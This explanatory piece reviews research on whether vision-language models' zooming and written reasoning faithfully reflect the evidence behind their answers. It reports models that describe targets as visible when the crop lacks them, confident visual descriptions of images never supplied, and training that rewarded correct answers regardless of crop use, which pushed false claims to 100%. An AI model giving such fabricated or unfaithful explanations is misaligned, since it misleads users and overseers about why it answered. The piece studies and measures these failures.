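A model that zooms in before answering seems to show its evidence, but the crop is a faithful explanation only if the answer depends on what the crop shows. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models with about 7 billion parameters that learned to zoom through reinforcement learning. They replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the photo and, in a separate test, inserted mistakes into the written reasoning.

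On V\*Bench, the wrong crops lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, while the mistakes in the text lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2. GPT-4o, as a judge, found that the original crops supported DeepEyes's answer in 50% of cases and Pixel-Reasoner's in 26%. However, Liu and colleagues kept the written reasoning unchanged when they replaced the crops. If the text already states that the head is red, the model can copy the answer from there, even if it originally got the color from the crop.

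Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided this problem by replacing the crops while the model was still working, so that it wrote its reasoning after receiving the wrong image. These are the results on V\*Bench for five of their six models:

| Model | No zooming | Zooming, real crops | Zooming, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
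| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

The content of the crops made no difference to DeepEyes's accuracy. It clearly affected the accuracy of Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B, but losing the evidence alone should not have pushed them below 31%, because both could answer more than 80% of the questions without any crop. They often detected that the crop didn't match the region requested and made more calls until they reached the limit, which happened in 85% of Mini-o3's runs. Accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers forced an answer at that point, so the wrong crops seem to have lowered accuracy not only by using up the calls.

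To measure the effect of a single crop, Wang and colleagues computed g, the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. They compared its value after the real crop with its value after a random crop, leaving everything before it the same:

$$\text{visual evidence gain} = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{random}}$$

With DeepEyes, a real crop raised g by 0.41 on average and a random crop raised it by 0.36, so about 87% of the increase came from zooming itself rather than from what the crop showed. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop raised g by 0.20 and a random crop raised it by almost nothing.

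Even so, zooming had little influence on most of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. In 71% of its runs, either the model was already nearly certain before the first crop or no crop raised g noticeably more than a random one would. The share was 73% for DeepEyes and 35% for Mini-o3. A crop made after the model has settled on an answer isn't the reason for that answer, though it might still be a useful check.

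### When the crop does matter

All of these are small models, and V\*Bench may be too easy to require zooming. Chen and colleagues tested larger models by replacing every crop with a black image. These models still had the whole photo, whereas the question-only test included no photo.

| Benchmark | Model | Question only | Photo, black crops | Photo, real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 84.3% | 97.4% |
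| | GPT-5.4 | 42.4% | 75.9% | 97.4% |
| VisualNeedle | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 12.0% | 56.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 6.3% | 8.3% | 31.2% |

Both models answered most V\*Bench questions correctly without usable crops, but most of their correct answers on VisualNeedle required the real crops. The same model can therefore depend on its crops for one question and hardly use them for another, and its written reasoning may look the same in both cases. If a user asks the question again without the cropping tool and gets the same answer, the model probably didn't need the crop.

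A model's internal attention can point to real evidence too. When *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) covered the regions its model attended to most, accuracy on V\*Bench fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Covering the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. This supports the attention map as an explanation, but it doesn't test whether the model's written reasons are accurate.

### Describing things that the crop doesn't show

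Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a model's written reasoning in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*. They replaced the model's first crop on V\*Bench with one that either contained the target or didn't, then checked whether the next reasoning step described the target as visible.

| Model | Claims to see an absent target | Denies seeing a visible target |
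|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes's output described the target as visible almost every time, whatever the crop showed. CodeV's output often described the target as not visible when the crop did show it, even though its training had rewarded zooming in on the right region. A reader who checked only the cited box would have accepted many of CodeV's crops without noticing that the text contradicted them.

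The problem can grow during training. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the rate of false claims rose from 52% to 100%, while accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. The researchers suggest that the model needed its crops less and less, but training continued to reward correct answers whether or not the model had used them.

FaithTWI is their attempt to fix this. During training, it selects questions for which the correct crop still improves the current model's accuracy by a set amount. It also rewards correct answers given without zooming when zooming isn't needed. The trained model's accuracy on V\*Bench was 90.1%, compared with 78.5% for the model it started from. But when it chose its own crops, it still reported the target as visible in 18% of the crops that missed it.

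### A fluent reason for a missing detail

When a branch hides the woodpecker's head, a CLIP-based explanation can give a misleading score, but it contains only the phrase "a red head" and a number. A language model can write that the bright red extends down to the neck and ends sharply at the white breast. This sounds like a careful observation, yet the model could have written it from what it learned about the species. (LLaVA's labels for bird concepts carried a similar risk, because its prompt named the species.)

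Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found an extreme form of this in models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked the models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and the researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on real images. On six widely used benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Some of that accuracy comes from ordinary guessing, but the results mean that a correct answer with a detailed visual reason is weak evidence that the model used the image.

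Unlike a CLIP score, a language model's answer can indicate that a detail isn't visible. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photo, probably because the detail had been lost. The Claude and Gemini models each answered that they couldn't tell in about half of these cases. The Gemini models gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in 43% to 48% of the cases. The Claude models did so in 5% to 9%, which made their stated confidence a much more useful warning of errors than Gemini's.

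Changing the visual evidence tests a model more directly than asking how confident it is. In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 687 pairs of images in which a small change reverses the correct answer to the same question. They measured how often a model answered correctly for both images and, among pairs where it got at least one right, how often it gave the same answer for both.

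| Model | Both images right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 53.0% |
| DeepEyes | 7.1% | 53.0% |

The larger models usually changed their answers when the evidence changed. DeepEyes, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to zoom, repeated its answers as often as the original model. Most of the images are computer-generated puzzles, so the results may not apply to small details in photos.

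When the second image followed the first in the same conversation, several models did much worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell to 69.1%, and Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 80.2% to 49.3%. Starting a new conversation for the edited photo is therefore a better way to test a stated reason. For the woodpecker, the edit could turn the red head brown. If the model still describes the head as red, its description didn't come from the head. If it describes a brown head but names the same species with the same confidence, it detected the color, but the color probably didn't determine its answer.
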